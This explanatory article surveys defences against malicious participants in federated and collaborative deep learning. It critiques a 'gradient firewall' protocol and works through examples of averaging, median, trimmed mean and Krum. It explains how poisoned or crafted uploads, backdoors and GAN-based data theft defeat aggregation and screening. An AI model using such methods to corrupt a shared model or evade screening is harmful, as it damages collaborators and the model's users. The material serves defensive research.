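# Screening uploaded gradients for malicious participants in collaborative deep learning

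## What does a training coordinator see, and why can one participant spoil the result?

In collaborative deep learning, several parties train one neural network together while each keeps its own data. Each party (a participant) trains a copy of the network on its own machines and sends the result to a server (the coordinator), which merges the results into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the best-known form federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They intended it for mobile phones, which hold photos and typed messages that are useful for training but private. Hospitals are another standard case. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes one that sees too few lung cancer patients to train a good detector alone, so it joins with others. More recently,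 strangers have pooled hardware over the internet to train language models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable machines could help train without the organisers' approval.

In all of these cases, the coordinator builds the shared model from uploads whose origin it cannot inspect. An upload is whatever a participant sends in one round. Some participants may send harmful uploads, on purpose or by accident. Screening means testing each upload before it can affect the model.

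### One training round

The coordinator starts a round by choosing participants and sending them the current parameters, the numbers that define the network. Each participant trains that copy on its own data, for one step or for many, and uploads the outcome. The coordinator then combines the uploads by an aggregation rule and updates the model, and the next round starts from the new parameters. The usual rule is a weighted average:

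xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η · Σₖ (nₖ/n) · Δₖ

Here xₜ is the vector of shared parameters at round t, Δₖ is the change that participant k proposes, nₖ is the number of training examples k holds, n is the total number of examples across all participants in the round, and η is a step size that the coordinator sets. With η = 1, the formula averages the participants' finished models, which is how McMahan and colleagues wrote Federated Averaging. Lidin and colleagues instead weight every selected participant equally. This also means the coordinator doesn't have to trust the participants' reports of nₖ, which it can't check because it never sees the data.

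Participants can produce Δₖ in two ways. In the simpler one, a participant computes a single gradient, the vector that lists how fast the error on its data rises as each parameter increases. It sends the gradient to the coordinator, which moves the parameters in the opposite direction. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) notes that every model update then requires communication, which is a serious drawback over slow connections.

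A participant can also take many training steps locally and send only the difference between the final and starting parameters. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) shows that the coordinator can reverse the sign of this difference and use it as a gradient in an ordinary optimiser, so it is called a pseudo-gradient. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds with this method than with single gradients. *DiLoCo* (2023) applied it to language models. In the Covenant run, each participant takes 30 local steps, then compresses the pseudo-gradient by a factor of more than 146 before uploading it.

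A pseudo-gradient is harder to judge than a gradient. A gradient depends on the shared parameters, which the coordinator knows, and on one batch of data. A pseudo-gradient combines many local steps, so it also depends on the order of the batches and the settings of the local optimiser. The coordinator knows the parameters used for the first step, but only the participant has held those used for the later ones. The parameters of honest participants with different data also diverge during these steps, which is called client drift.

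### What the coordinator cannot check

The coordinator receives a list of numbers from each participant but does not see the training examples, labels or computation behind it. A hospital could produce a list of the same length from 4,000 correctly labelled scans, from the same scans with the labels swapped, or from a random number generator. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that in distributed training generally, the other machines cannot check that a proposed update comes from a correct computation on real data.

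A coordinator can know a little more when the training data is public. In the Covenant run, the organisers assign each participant a portion of a web text collection, so the coordinator knows which text a participant was supposed to use, though not whether it did. Some other systems let the coordinator see less by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the uploads.

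When the coordinator can see individual uploads, it can judge each one by measuring it, comparing it with others from the same round or the same sender, or applying it to the model and observing the effect.

### Who the attacker is

Any claim that a defence works depends on a threat model, a set of assumptions about how many participants are malicious, what they know and what they want.

Researchers studying attacks that do general damage commonly assume that the attacker controls 20 to 50 per cent of participants. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) consider this unrealistic for phones. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of them would mean buying or breaking into 250 million devices and keeping them hidden from anti-malware services. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical ceiling at 0.1 per cent of participants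 for an attacker who only tampers with training data and 0.01 per cent for one who takes over the device.

Their estimate assumes that the operator has already dealt with Sybil identities, which are several accounts controlled by one party. That is harder to assume when anyone on the internet can join. Such runs also have few participants, because each one needs a lot of hardware (at least eight B200 GPUs in the Covenant run). A single malicious participant is therefore a larger share of the total, and the pessimistic figures look less strange. *SENTINEL* (2026), which studies decentralised training where each worker runs one slice of the network, mostly tests with 37.5 per cent of workers malicious (three for every five honest ones).

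Assumptions about what attackers know and whether they collude vary just as much. Blanchard and colleagues assume that malicious participants know the aggregation rule, know what the honest participants are uploading, and act together. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that attackers collude and know the rule, but limit them to the data on the devices they control. The stronger assumption is implausible in most deployments, but it is still useful because a defence that withstands such attackers will also withstand the same number of less informed ones.

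Attackers have three main aims. The first is untargeted poisoning, which makes the model worse at everything. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that this damage can go unnoticed, since an operator whose model reaches 78 to 82 per cent accuracy may never find out that 85 per cent was possible. The second is a targeted change, which makes the model give wrong outputs for chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs as they were. Its stealthiest form is the backdoor. In the version that Guo and colleagues describe, the attacker adds a small mark to some training images and labels them wrongly, so that the model learns to associate the mark with the wrong label while its accuracy on unmarked images stays normal. The third aim is to steal other participants' data. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) covers an attack in which an ordinary participant trains a generative network alongside the shared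 model to imitate examples that the participant does not hold. An attacker can also combine aims. In *GuardFed*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) construct an attack that both lowers accuracy and skews the model's treatment of groups such as men and women.

An attacker can poison the model by corrupting its own data and then running the training code as instructed, or by altering the upload directly. Corrupted data still has to pass through a real gradient computation, which limits the values the attacker can upload. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No data can make that gradient 7, but an attacker who edits the upload can write in a 7. In their tests on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where uploads were combined by plain averaging, poisoned data from 0.1 per cent of participants lowered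 accuracy from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent. Altered uploads from a tenth as many participants, 0.01 per cent, lowered it to 73.4 per cent.

A harmful upload does not prove that anybody meant harm. *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the 2017 conference version of the paper by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data among the causes of failure, along with deliberate attack. The term Byzantine covers all of these, because a Byzantine participant may send anything for any reason. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a detector cannot distinguish untargeted sabotage from arbitrary failure. The coordinator hardly needs to know the cause to decide whether to use an upload, but the cause matters a good deal more in deciding whether to expel the sender.

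### Five uploads and an average

Suppose five participants with equal weight train a model that has two parameters. Four honest participants upload the changes (1.0, 1.0), (1.1, 0.9), (0.9, 1.1) and (1.0, 0.7), which average to (1.0, 0.925). The fifth uploads (−3, −3), and the average of all five falls to (0.2, 0.14). The model still moves in roughly the right direction, but less than a fifth as far.

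The fifth participant could have done much more damage. Suppose it wants the average to be (−1, −1), so that training runs backwards. The five uploads must then sum to (−5, −5). The honest uploads sum to (4.0, 3.7), so the fifth participant needs to upload (−9.0, −8.7).

Blanchard and colleagues prove that this always works. Let the aggregation rule be any linear combination F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where the V's are the uploads and none of the weights λ is zero. Then a single Byzantine participant can make F equal any vector U it likes. If it holds position n, it uploads

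Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and everything except U cancels. Giving the attacker a smaller weight does not help, since it only has to send a proportionally larger vector. A weight of zero would help, but to set it the coordinator must already know which participant is Byzantine. The root of the problem is that under a linear rule an upload's pull on the result grows with its size and never levels off. To hit U exactly the attacker has to know the honest sum. To wreck the round it needs no such knowledge, because any sufficiently enormous vector will do.

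Yet plain averaging holds up better in practice than this suggests. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that models still trained to fairly high accuracy under it at the attacker percentages they consider realistic, and they present this as contradicting the claim that one compromised participant is enough to stop convergence. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the proof concerns a round in which the attacker takes part and may upload anything. In the phone setting, a large part of the explanation is probably that attackers rarely take part, and the honest rounds in between can repair much of the harm. The coordinator draws perhaps 50 participants per round from a population of thousands or more, so if one device in 10,000 is compromised, a compromised device takes part in about one round in 200.

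In a small group where everyone takes part in every round, a malicious participant is present in every round. For banks and hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on contracts and professionally maintained software to keep out altered uploads, but a training run open to strangers has neither.

### False alarms, misses and honest differences

A coordinator that screens uploads can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is flagging an honest participant, and a miss is passing a malicious one. In the example, (−3, −3) is easy to spot, but the honest (1.0, 0.7) is harder to judge. If the coordinator rejects every upload whose second number is below 0.8, it stops the attacker but also raises a false alarm. If it lowers the limit to 0.5, it accepts the honest upload but would also accept a malicious (0.9, 0.6), which moves the average to (0.98, 0.86). That shift is small, but the attacker can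 repeat it every round.

An honest upload may differ from the others because its sender has unusual data. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each participant's examples are a random draw from one common pool. McMahan and colleagues express this condition in terms of loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If examples are assigned to participants at random, the loss on any one participant's data matches the overall loss on average. If the data are non-IID, the loss on one participant's data can be an arbitrarily poor approximation of the overall loss. Data on phones are non-IID almost by definition, since each phone holds what one person types and photographs.

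Reddi and colleagues measure the difference by the average squared gap between each participant's gradient and the overall gradient. This gap is zero for IID data. Li and colleagues state that filters for statistical outliers work far less well on non-IID data, because the natural variation among honest uploads hides small malicious changes.

The rarity of attackers makes the problem worse. Suppose one participant in 1,000 is malicious, and a test flags every malicious participant but also 1 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 participants, it flags about eleven, ten of them honest. Researchers usually report recall (the share of malicious participants that the test flags) and precision (the share of flagged participants who are malicious). In *SENTINEL*'s experiments, recall was high early in training, but precision was low because training was still volatile and the detection thresholds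 had not settled.

### What the coordinator can do with a suspect

The simplest response is to reject the upload, which restores the average in the example to (1.0, 0.925). If the coordinator also rejects the honest upload (1.0, 0.7), the average becomes (1.0, 1.0) and omits whatever was distinctive in that participant's data.

A coordinator can limit each upload's influence without deciding who is malicious. Lidin and colleagues rescale uploads relative to their median length, so that no participant can dominate by sending very large numbers. The median length of the five example uploads is about 1.42. Shortening (−3, −3) to that length gives roughly (−1.0, −1.0), and the average recovers to (0.60, 0.54), though some of the damage remains.

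The coordinator can also exclude the sender from later rounds. This stops a repeat offender unless it can return under a new account. It also makes a false alarm much more harmful, because an honest participant loses its place and the model permanently loses that participant's data.

Finally, the coordinator can recompute the work and compare the result with the upload. This gives direct evidence about what the participant did, but it requires the training data, so it can't be used where privacy was the reason for collaborating. A full check also takes about as much computation as the original work. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which introduced the screening system that the Covenant run later used, distinguishes this kind of verification from judging whether a contribution is useful. Recomputation confirms that a participant carried out a prescribed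 calculation exactly, so a participant who had found a better way to train would fail. Organizers of an open run who want such improvements have reason to judge the upload by its effect on the model.

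## How does the low-cost gradient firewall work, and what was it shown to stop?

In *A Robust Adversary Detection-Deactivation Method for Metaverse-oriented Collaborative Deep Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose a protocol that combines several lightweight defences. The coordinator limits how often each participant can download the model, runs two quick tests on every upload, and keeps the upload away from the model until it passes. They call the part that holds uploads back a firewall. They designed the protocol for virtual shopping, where customers send in body measurements to see themselves in clothes for sale. Their experiment uses radar images of military vehicles as a stand-in for sensitive data.

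Li and colleagues list five threats. A dishonest coordinator could extract private information from uploads. A participant could use the downloaded model to imitate other participants' data. A participant could also upload gradients computed from mislabelled or irrelevant images, or gradients so small or so large that training stalls or diverges. The last two threats are a participant adding classes that don't exist and a participant uploading malicious parameters to a model that is already partly trained. The protocol covers every threat except the dishonest coordinator, which they leave out because they think a server is easier to regulate than scattered participants.

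### How a participant can imitate someone else's data

They focus mostly on data theft. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) devised this attack in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that compete during training. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these images from real ones. The generator improves by using the discriminator's output, without ever receiving a real image. Hitaj and colleagues compare it to a police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's reactions.

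Training a GAN's discriminator normally requires real images. In collaborative learning, an attacker can use the shared model as the discriminator, because the other participants train it on their own images. Suppose a victim holds images of handwritten 3s and 1s, and the attacker holds only 1s. The attacker downloads the shared model, which has learned from the victim to recognize 3s, and makes a private copy. The attacker then trains a generator until the copy classifies its images as 3s.

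The attacker can also influence what the victim reveals. It labels its fake 3s as another class, adds them to its own training data and uploads the result of training. In the next round, the victim's training has to separate real 3s from the fakes, so the victim's upload carries finer detail about real 3s. The attacker downloads the improved model and repeats the process.

The attacker copies the model and trains the generator on its own machine, so the coordinator sees only an ordinary download. The mislabelled fakes are the only part of the attack that leaves a trace, because the attacker computes part of its upload from false labels. To stay hidden, an attacker can leave out the fakes and accept worse images. Hitaj and colleagues tested the attack with and without the fakes on handwritten digits and found that the fakes made the stolen images much clearer after 50 passes through each participant's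 data.

They also tested the attack on faces. Forty honest participants each held pictures of one person, and the attacker held no data, but its generator still reconstructed the face of the person it targeted. Adding noise to the uploads to hide individual training examples did not prevent this unless the noise was so strong that it also stopped the shared model from learning. Hitaj and colleagues expected that noise designed to hide a participant's whole contribution would work, but they did not know how to build a practical system around it.

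The attacker gets a typical member of a class, which is not always a secret. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) points out that the generated images resemble the training data only if all members of the class look alike. This is true of a class containing one person's face, but much less so of a class such as "horse". When Hitaj and colleagues ran a generator on a class of horse photographs, the images revealed that the class contained animals, probably horses. That is harmless in most settings, but they note that a similar hint about medical records could matter, for example if an attacker learns that all of a victim's patients have cancer. Researchers still study the attack on sensitive images, including MRI data in *Exposing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Federated Learning* (Islam, Neupane and colleagues, 2025).

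The attack also gets harder in large groups. Hitaj and colleagues had participants train in turn. Huang, Lei and Xiang (2023), in *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning*, repeated the attack under Federated Averaging, where the coordinator merges many uploads at once. With ten participants, all active in every round, the attacker had recognisable images after 20 rounds. The attacker never obtained recognisable images when there were 200 participants, at least half of them active in each round, because averaging diluted the influence of its fakes.

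### Limiting downloads

Li and colleagues reason that a GAN improves only through continual contact with the shared model, so an attacker has to download the model often. They give each participant a credential that allows a limited number of downloads. Once a participant uses them up, the coordinator blocks further requests until it issues a new credential. They call this heuristic scanning, a term from antivirus software for judging a program by its behaviour.

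The results of Huang and colleagues support the idea that the theft takes many downloads. They counted the rounds that the attacker needed in different groups:

| Share taking part each round | 10 participants | 50 participants | 100 participants | 200 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 77 | 393 | failed |
| Half | 50 | 89 | 120 | failed |
| 30 per cent | 95 | 72 | 110 | 198 |
| 10 per cent | 149 | 211 | 188 | 320 |

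Assuming participants download the model only in the rounds they join, the attacker in the group of ten at 10 per cent participation needed about 15 downloads over 149 rounds, the fewest of any setting in the table. A limit of fewer than 15 downloads would have stopped the attack in all of these settings before it produced a recognisable image.

But it would have cut off the honest participants at the same point, because when all ten participants join every round, each has made 20 downloads by round 20. Hitaj and colleagues assume an attacker who takes turns and downloads exactly as much as the participants agreed in advance. In their face experiment, the generator queried the discriminator more often than in the digit experiment, but it queried the attacker's own copy, so the coordinator's download count did not change.

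The credential therefore limits how much any participant can learn from the shared model, but it also means that honest participants contribute to fewer rounds. It does not identify the thief, because a participant that requests the model unusually often may have an unreliable connection or may have restarted after a crash. An attacker with several accounts also gets several credentials. Li and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that the theft happens locally and that a coordinator can hardly restrict what happens after the download. For future work, they suggest embedding signatures that would destroy the gradients if someone used them in such an attack.

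The protocol also gives each participant its own time slot. One trains from epoch 1 to epoch h (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the next from h to m, and so on. If the model gets worse during a slot, the coordinator knows whose uploads to examine. A coordinator that merges 50 uploads can't tell from a poor result alone which of them caused it.

But participants with separate slots cannot train in parallel, so ten participants who each need an hour take ten hours in total instead of one. Separate slots also remove the averaging that diluted the attacker's influence in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. If the slots recur, participants alternate as they did in the original demonstration of the theft. If each participant gets only one slot, the attacker cannot alternate with the victim, but the model will probably drift towards the data of whoever trained last. Li and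 colleagues did not test either arrangement with several participants.

### Checking the shape of an upload

The coordinator attaches a small array of numbers, which Li and colleagues call the adversary detection node, to the model that participants download, and inspects it when the upload arrives. In their example, the array has the shape [10, 1, H, W], for ten classes, one colour channel (the images are greyscale), and the image height and width, both 100 pixels. If a participant has added an eleventh class or trained on colour images, the shape no longer matches and the coordinator holds back the upload.

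This check takes almost no computation and catches mistakes such as a participant loading the wrong dataset. It also makes it harder to add classes that don't exist, the threat it suits best. However, it covers only the form of an upload. In the earlier example with two parameters, the malicious upload (−3, −3) has the same shape as the honest (1.0, 1.0). A participant who swaps the labels on its images or reverses the sign of its gradient still sends a gradient for ten classes and one channel.

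The data thief can also pass. In their digit experiments, Hitaj and colleagues gave the model an eleventh output for the fakes, which a strict limit of ten classes would have excluded. But the attack doesn't need an extra output. In their general description, the attacker puts the fakes into a class it openly declared before training, and the array then comes back unchanged.

### The layer that blocks learning

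The firewall is an extra layer in the coordinator's copy of the network. All its weights are 1 and all its biases are 0, so signals pass through it unchanged when it is open. To close it, the coordinator applies 100 per cent dropout. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random share of a layer's outputs, so at 100 per cent it switches off all of them.

Li and colleagues explain the effect with the chain rule, which neural networks use to work out how each weight should change. For a weight w in the last layer, the rule is

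∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂out × ∂out/∂in × ∂in/∂w

where L is the loss, "in" is the weighted sum that enters a unit and "out" is what leaves it. The dropout layer adds another factor, m, for every weight whose signal has to pass through it:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂out × m × ∂out/∂in × ∂in/∂w

When the layer is open, m is 1 and the update is applied as usual, but when it is closed, m is 0, so the product is 0 and the weight keeps its old value. Li and colleagues consider this complete block more powerful and more straightforward than an earlier defence, which adjusted the learning rate to stop the attacker's generator from converging.

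The coordinator closes the gate when the array comes back altered or when the test run described below shows that the model has deteriorated. A malicious upload that passes both tests still gets through, because the gate itself does not distinguish good uploads from bad ones.

It is also unclear what the layer adds over discarding a distrusted upload, which the coordinator can do by giving it a weight of zero in the average. A dropout layer blocks gradients that a network computes by backpropagation, but a participant's upload is a gradient that has already been computed, and the coordinator usually adds it directly to the parameters without backpropagation. The layer would matter only if the coordinator continued training the network itself using what it receives.

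Li and colleagues also argue that blocking gradients protects other participants' data from the attacker. This seems wrong if the attacker already has the model, because the generator learns by backpropagation through the attacker's own copy. The coordinator's dropout layer doesn't affect that copy, and if the download includes the layer, the attacker can delete it.

### Trying the upload on one branch

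The firewall relies mainly on a test run to detect malicious uploads. The coordinator applies the upload to a copy of the trained model, fine-tunes that copy and compares its performance with a benchmark. If performance falls markedly, the coordinator treats the upload as suspect. Li and colleagues liken this test to precautions against rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep inside an operating system. Because the test measures the effect of an upload, it could catch a reversed gradient or one computed from swapped labels, which the shape check could not.

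To make the test cheap, they use a network with several branches. Each branch processes an image of the same vehicle from a different angle, and the network merges the results before it names the vehicle. For a quick test, the coordinator activates only one branch. They compared a one-branch network with a four-branch one:

| | One branch | Four branches |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.6% | 91.8% |
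| Precision | 82.7% | 91.5% |
| Recall | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| Frames per second | 127 | 47 |
| Parameters | 6.66 million | 19.3 million |

The one-branch network ran 2.7 times as fast as the four-branch network, with 35 per cent of the parameters. At these speeds, testing an upload on 1,000 examples would take about 8 seconds instead of 21, and testing 50 uploads would take under 7 minutes instead of nearly 18. The actual saving could differ, because these figures are for classifying images and exclude the time for fine-tuning. Still, the claim that one branch takes less computation to run than four is well supported.

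The comparison does not test whether one branch is enough to detect an attack. If the one-branch network is part of the larger one, the test leaves out about 65 per cent of the parameters. An attacker who altered only one of the four branches would escape detection whenever the coordinator activated a different one, which would happen three times out of four if the coordinator chose at random. The coordinator could test every branch in turn, but would lose most of the saving.

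The coordinator also has to decide how large a drop in accuracy counts as deterioration, and Li and colleagues give no threshold. Their results suggest that it can't be very small. They report a best test accuracy of 95.58 per cent for the full network and a "more robust" figure of 91.83 per cent, so accuracy varied by almost four percentage points without an attack. If honest uploads cause swings of that size, an attack that lowers accuracy by two points would be hard to recognise. The limited number of test examples also causes some variation in any such test. A backdoor is even harder to detect this way because it hardly affects accuracy.

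The design also suits some networks better than others. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, run their layers in sequence, so they have no separate branch that the coordinator could run alone. Li and colleagues list transformers among the cases that future versions should cover.

### From a warning to permanent exclusion

When an upload fails either test, the system displays a warning, reduces the sender's data transmission rate and sends the upload to specialists for manual review. If the specialists confirm an attack, the coordinator permanently blocks that participant. If an upload passes both tests, the coordinator opens the firewall and turns the participant's test score into a confidence value, which scales the weight of that participant's branch in the merged network.

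If gradients vanish or explode, Li and colleagues would consider blacklisting the sender for a second check. If the model only performs worse, they would isolate the sender with a slower connection but not blacklist it, because an innocent participant may upload bad gradients by mistake.

That caution is sensible, and it should apply at least as much to exploding gradients. They often result from ordinary errors, such as setting the learning rate too high, and a competent attacker has good reason to avoid them because they are easy to spot. Slowing the connection is also an odd response to a harmful upload. Delaying the next download might hinder a data thief, but a poisoned gradient is just as damaging when it arrives slowly.

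Manual review is a good safeguard against expelling honest participants, but it could become the most laborious part of a protocol that is meant to require little work. If the tests raised a false alarm for 1 per cent of honest uploads, specialists would have to review 500 of them in a run with 50 honest participants and 1,000 rounds. Each upload would be a list of up to 19.3 million numbers, without the data behind it. Li and colleagues do not explain how a specialist would tell from such a list whether the sender was malicious, careless or just unusual.

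### What the experiment measured

The experiment used MSTAR, a public collection of aerial radar images covering ten categories of military vehicle, including tanks, armoured carriers, trucks and howitzers. Li and colleagues trained their network on a single laptop, using 70 per cent of the data for training, 10 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing. They measured how accurately it recognised the vehicles and how fast it ran.

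They describe no tests with malicious uploads or a group of participants, so they don't report how many harmful uploads the protocol caught or how many honest ones it flagged. The 91.5 per cent precision and 92.5 per cent recall in their results measure how well the network distinguished one vehicle from another. Researchers also use precision and recall to evaluate screening, so these figures are easy to mistake for detection rates.

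*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses the threat that Li and colleagues leave out, a coordinator that attacks its participants. Participants run the checks, which the researchers tested by staging real attacks and counting missed attacks and false alarms. In one set of tests with a standard image collection, the checks found every attack, with a false-alarm rate of zero in groups of 10 participants and 0.1 per cent in groups of 100. These results don't apply to screening uploads, but they are the kind of evidence that the firewall lacks.

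The evidence on data theft is one pair of generated images. One closely resembles the original radar image, and the other is mostly noise. Li and colleagues present them as a successful and an unsuccessful attack, but the caption and the text disagree about which is which. They also don't say how many downloads the attacker had in each case. The pair shows that a generator can succeed or fail on this kind of data, as Hitaj and colleagues had already shown for digits and faces, but it doesn't show that the credential caused the different outcomes.

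Li and colleagues conclude that the structure can "theoretically" perform well in protecting private data and defending against the GAN attack. That description is fair, because they measured the overhead of running one branch but supported their claims about stopping attackers only with argument.

### Looking for the thief's upload

Some data thieves use mislabelled fakes that influence their uploads, and a coordinator could look for that influence to catch them. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *DeGain*. They found that the tampering gives an uploaded model distinguishable characteristics, and they built a meta-classifier, a second model that classifies uploaded models by their parameters. The coordinator extracts features from each upload and runs the meta-classifier on them before updating the shared model.

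They tested the method on the same digit and face datasets that Hitaj and colleagues used. They report that detection accuracy was up to 90 per cent, the theft failed, and the shared model performed almost as well as before. This is much more direct evidence than Li and colleagues offer, because the coordinator had to tell manipulated uploads from honest ones. The method also doesn't depend on the thief downloading more often than anyone else.

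Accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so two detectors with the same 90 per cent accuracy can behave very differently. If a detector were right about 90 per cent of honest uploads and 90 per cent of malicious ones, a group of 100 honest participants and one thief would produce about ten false alarms per round, and the thief would be flagged nine times out of ten. That could be good enough for leaving an upload out of one round, but not for expelling its sender. The meta-classifier also cannot detect a thief who trains a generator without uploading any fakes, because that thief does not tamper with anything.

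Two other defences against the theft restrict what a thief can get from a download, as the credential is supposed to do, but without having to guess who the thief is. *Secure collaborative deep learning against GAN attacks in the internet of things* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) places a trusted third party between participants and the server. *MP-CLF* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) disguises, or "blinds", the model's parameters from the participants, and reports that this completely resisted the attack on two image collections.

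Huang and colleagues tried limiting the size of the values in every upload, which treats all participants alike. With the tightest limit they tested, the attack no longer produced recognisable digits, and the shared model still reached 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.1 per cent under the loosest limit. Looser limits did not stop the attack, and neither did sending only a fraction of the values, even when participants dropped 90 per cent of them.

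Potential victims can also protect themselves. In *Exploiting Defenses against GAN-Based Feature Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, Zhang and Luo (2020) have a participant train a generator to produce images that are useful for classification but unrecognisable to people. Training on these images alone lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so they mix each one with a real image, which recovers much of the loss. An attacker who imitates this participant's data then gets the obscured version, even if the coordinator never notices the attack.

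## Can comparing uploads with one another expose the malicious ones?

The firewall's main test measures each upload's effect on the model, so the coordinator needs test data and computing time for every upload. Comparing uploads from the same round with one another requires no test data. The coordinator can treat each upload as a vector and measure its length, its direction and its distance from the others.

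Comparing uploads can expose malicious ones if most participants are honest and if honest uploads resemble each other more than they resemble malicious ones. Blanchard and colleagues formalise both conditions for Krum, their rule for choosing among uploads. They assume that every honest upload is an independent random draw from one distribution centred on the true gradient, and that the number f of malicious participants out of n satisfies 2f + 2 < n. A group of 100 could then include up to 48 attackers. Non-IID data break the assumption about honest uploads, because each participant draws from its own distribution. Methods differ a lot in how they handle non-IID data.

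### Length limits and middle values

The mildest method is a norm limit, which caps the length (norm) of each upload. If an upload Δₖ is longer than a limit B, the coordinator shortens it and keeps its direction:

Δₖ′ = Δₖ · min(1, B / ‖Δₖ‖)

With n equally weighted participants, no upload can then contribute more than B/n to the length of the average. The coordinator can fix B in advance or derive it from the round, as the Covenant organisers do with the median length. In the five-upload example, limiting the length undid only part of the damage, because the shortened malicious upload still pointed backwards and was still included in the average. At worst, norm limits shorten the uploads of unusual honest participants, but they don't identify which participants are malicious.

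The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2018, handle each parameter separately. For parameter j, the coordinator lines up the n values that the participants sent:

median: Δ[j] = the middle value of Δ₁[j], …, Δₙ[j]

trimmed mean: Δ[j] = the average of the n − 2c values left after removing the c largest and the c smallest

In the example, the first parameter has the values −3, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the second has −3, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The median is (1.0, 0.9), which is very close to the honest average of (1.0, 0.925), although no participant sent that pair. The trimmed mean with c = 1 is about (0.97, 0.87). Neither result would change if the attacker had sent −3,000,000 instead of −3. As long as honest participants are in the majority, the median of each parameter equals an honest value or lies between two of them.

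But taking the median amounts to a majority vote on every parameter, so it also overrides honest minorities. Suppose one hospital in five treats a rare disease, and its upload would raise some parameter by 1.0 while the other four would leave it at 0. The average moves the parameter by 0.2, but the median doesn't move it at all, in this round or any later one.

In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these rules reduce performance when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, plain averaging reached 82.0 per cent accuracy, the trimmed mean 81.2 and the median only 62.1. On MIND, a set of news-reading records, they scored how well the model ranked articles, with guessing scoring 50. Plain averaging scored 65.2, the trimmed mean 61.3 and the median 54.1, so the median lost most of plain averaging's gain over guessing.

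Non-IID data also make malicious uploads harder to screen out. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, tested the trimmed mean and the median on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. They used the Trim attack, which was designed specifically against these two rules. With the digits spread unevenly among participants, the attack raised the error rate from 6 to 27 per cent under the trimmed mean and from 5 to 23 per cent under the median. When the spread was more uneven, with each participant holding only four of the ten digits, the error rates under the same attack were 42 and 58 per cent respectively.

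### Krum and the nearest neighbours

Krum selects one whole upload instead of assembling a new one from parts. The coordinator measures the distance between every pair of uploads, a cost that grows with the square of the number of participants. It then gives each upload i a score,

s(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 uploads nearest to i. The upload with the lowest score becomes the update for the round. In the example n is 5, and if the coordinator assumes one attacker, each score adds up the squared distances to the two nearest uploads:

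| Upload | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 1.0) | 0.02 + 0.02 | 0.04 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | 0.02 + 0.05 | 0.07 |
| (0.9, 1.1) | 0.02 + 0.08 | 0.10 |
| (1.0, 0.7) | 0.05 + 0.09 | 0.14 |
| (−3, −3) | 29.69 + 32.00 | 61.69 |

The coordinator updates the model with (1.0, 1.0) and discards the rest. The attacker's score is about 440 times the highest honest one, so the attacker is clearly the outlier. However, (1.0, 0.7) scores worst among the honest uploads, and Krum would pass it over in every round like this one. A participant whose data are always unusual could take part in the whole run without ever influencing the model.

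A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring uploads. In this example, averaging the lowest-scoring four gives the average of the honest uploads, (1.0, 0.925), while averaging only three leaves out the unusual participant again. The right number to average depends on how many participants are malicious, which the coordinator has to guess.

Krum ignores distant uploads because, as Blanchard and colleagues explain, two cooperating attackers can defeat the simpler rule of choosing the upload with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose one attacker joins the four honest participants from the example and sends (−9.0, −8.7). The average of those five uploads is (−1, −1), which the second attacker then sends. Its total squared distance to the other five is 154, while the best honest upload has 196, so the simpler rule picks (−1, −1) and moves the model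 away from where the honest uploads would take it. Counting only near neighbours removes the first attacker's influence. However, Krum's guarantee against two attackers requires at least seven participants, and this example has six.

Krum can still choose a malicious upload. If the attacker in the five-upload example sends (1.0, 0.8), that upload gets the lowest score, 0.03, and the coordinator uses it. The proof allows for this. To be chosen, a malicious upload must be about as close to its neighbours as honest uploads are to theirs, which limits how far it can be from the true gradient. In this example, the attacker moves the result only from (1.0, 1.0) to (1.0, 0.8).

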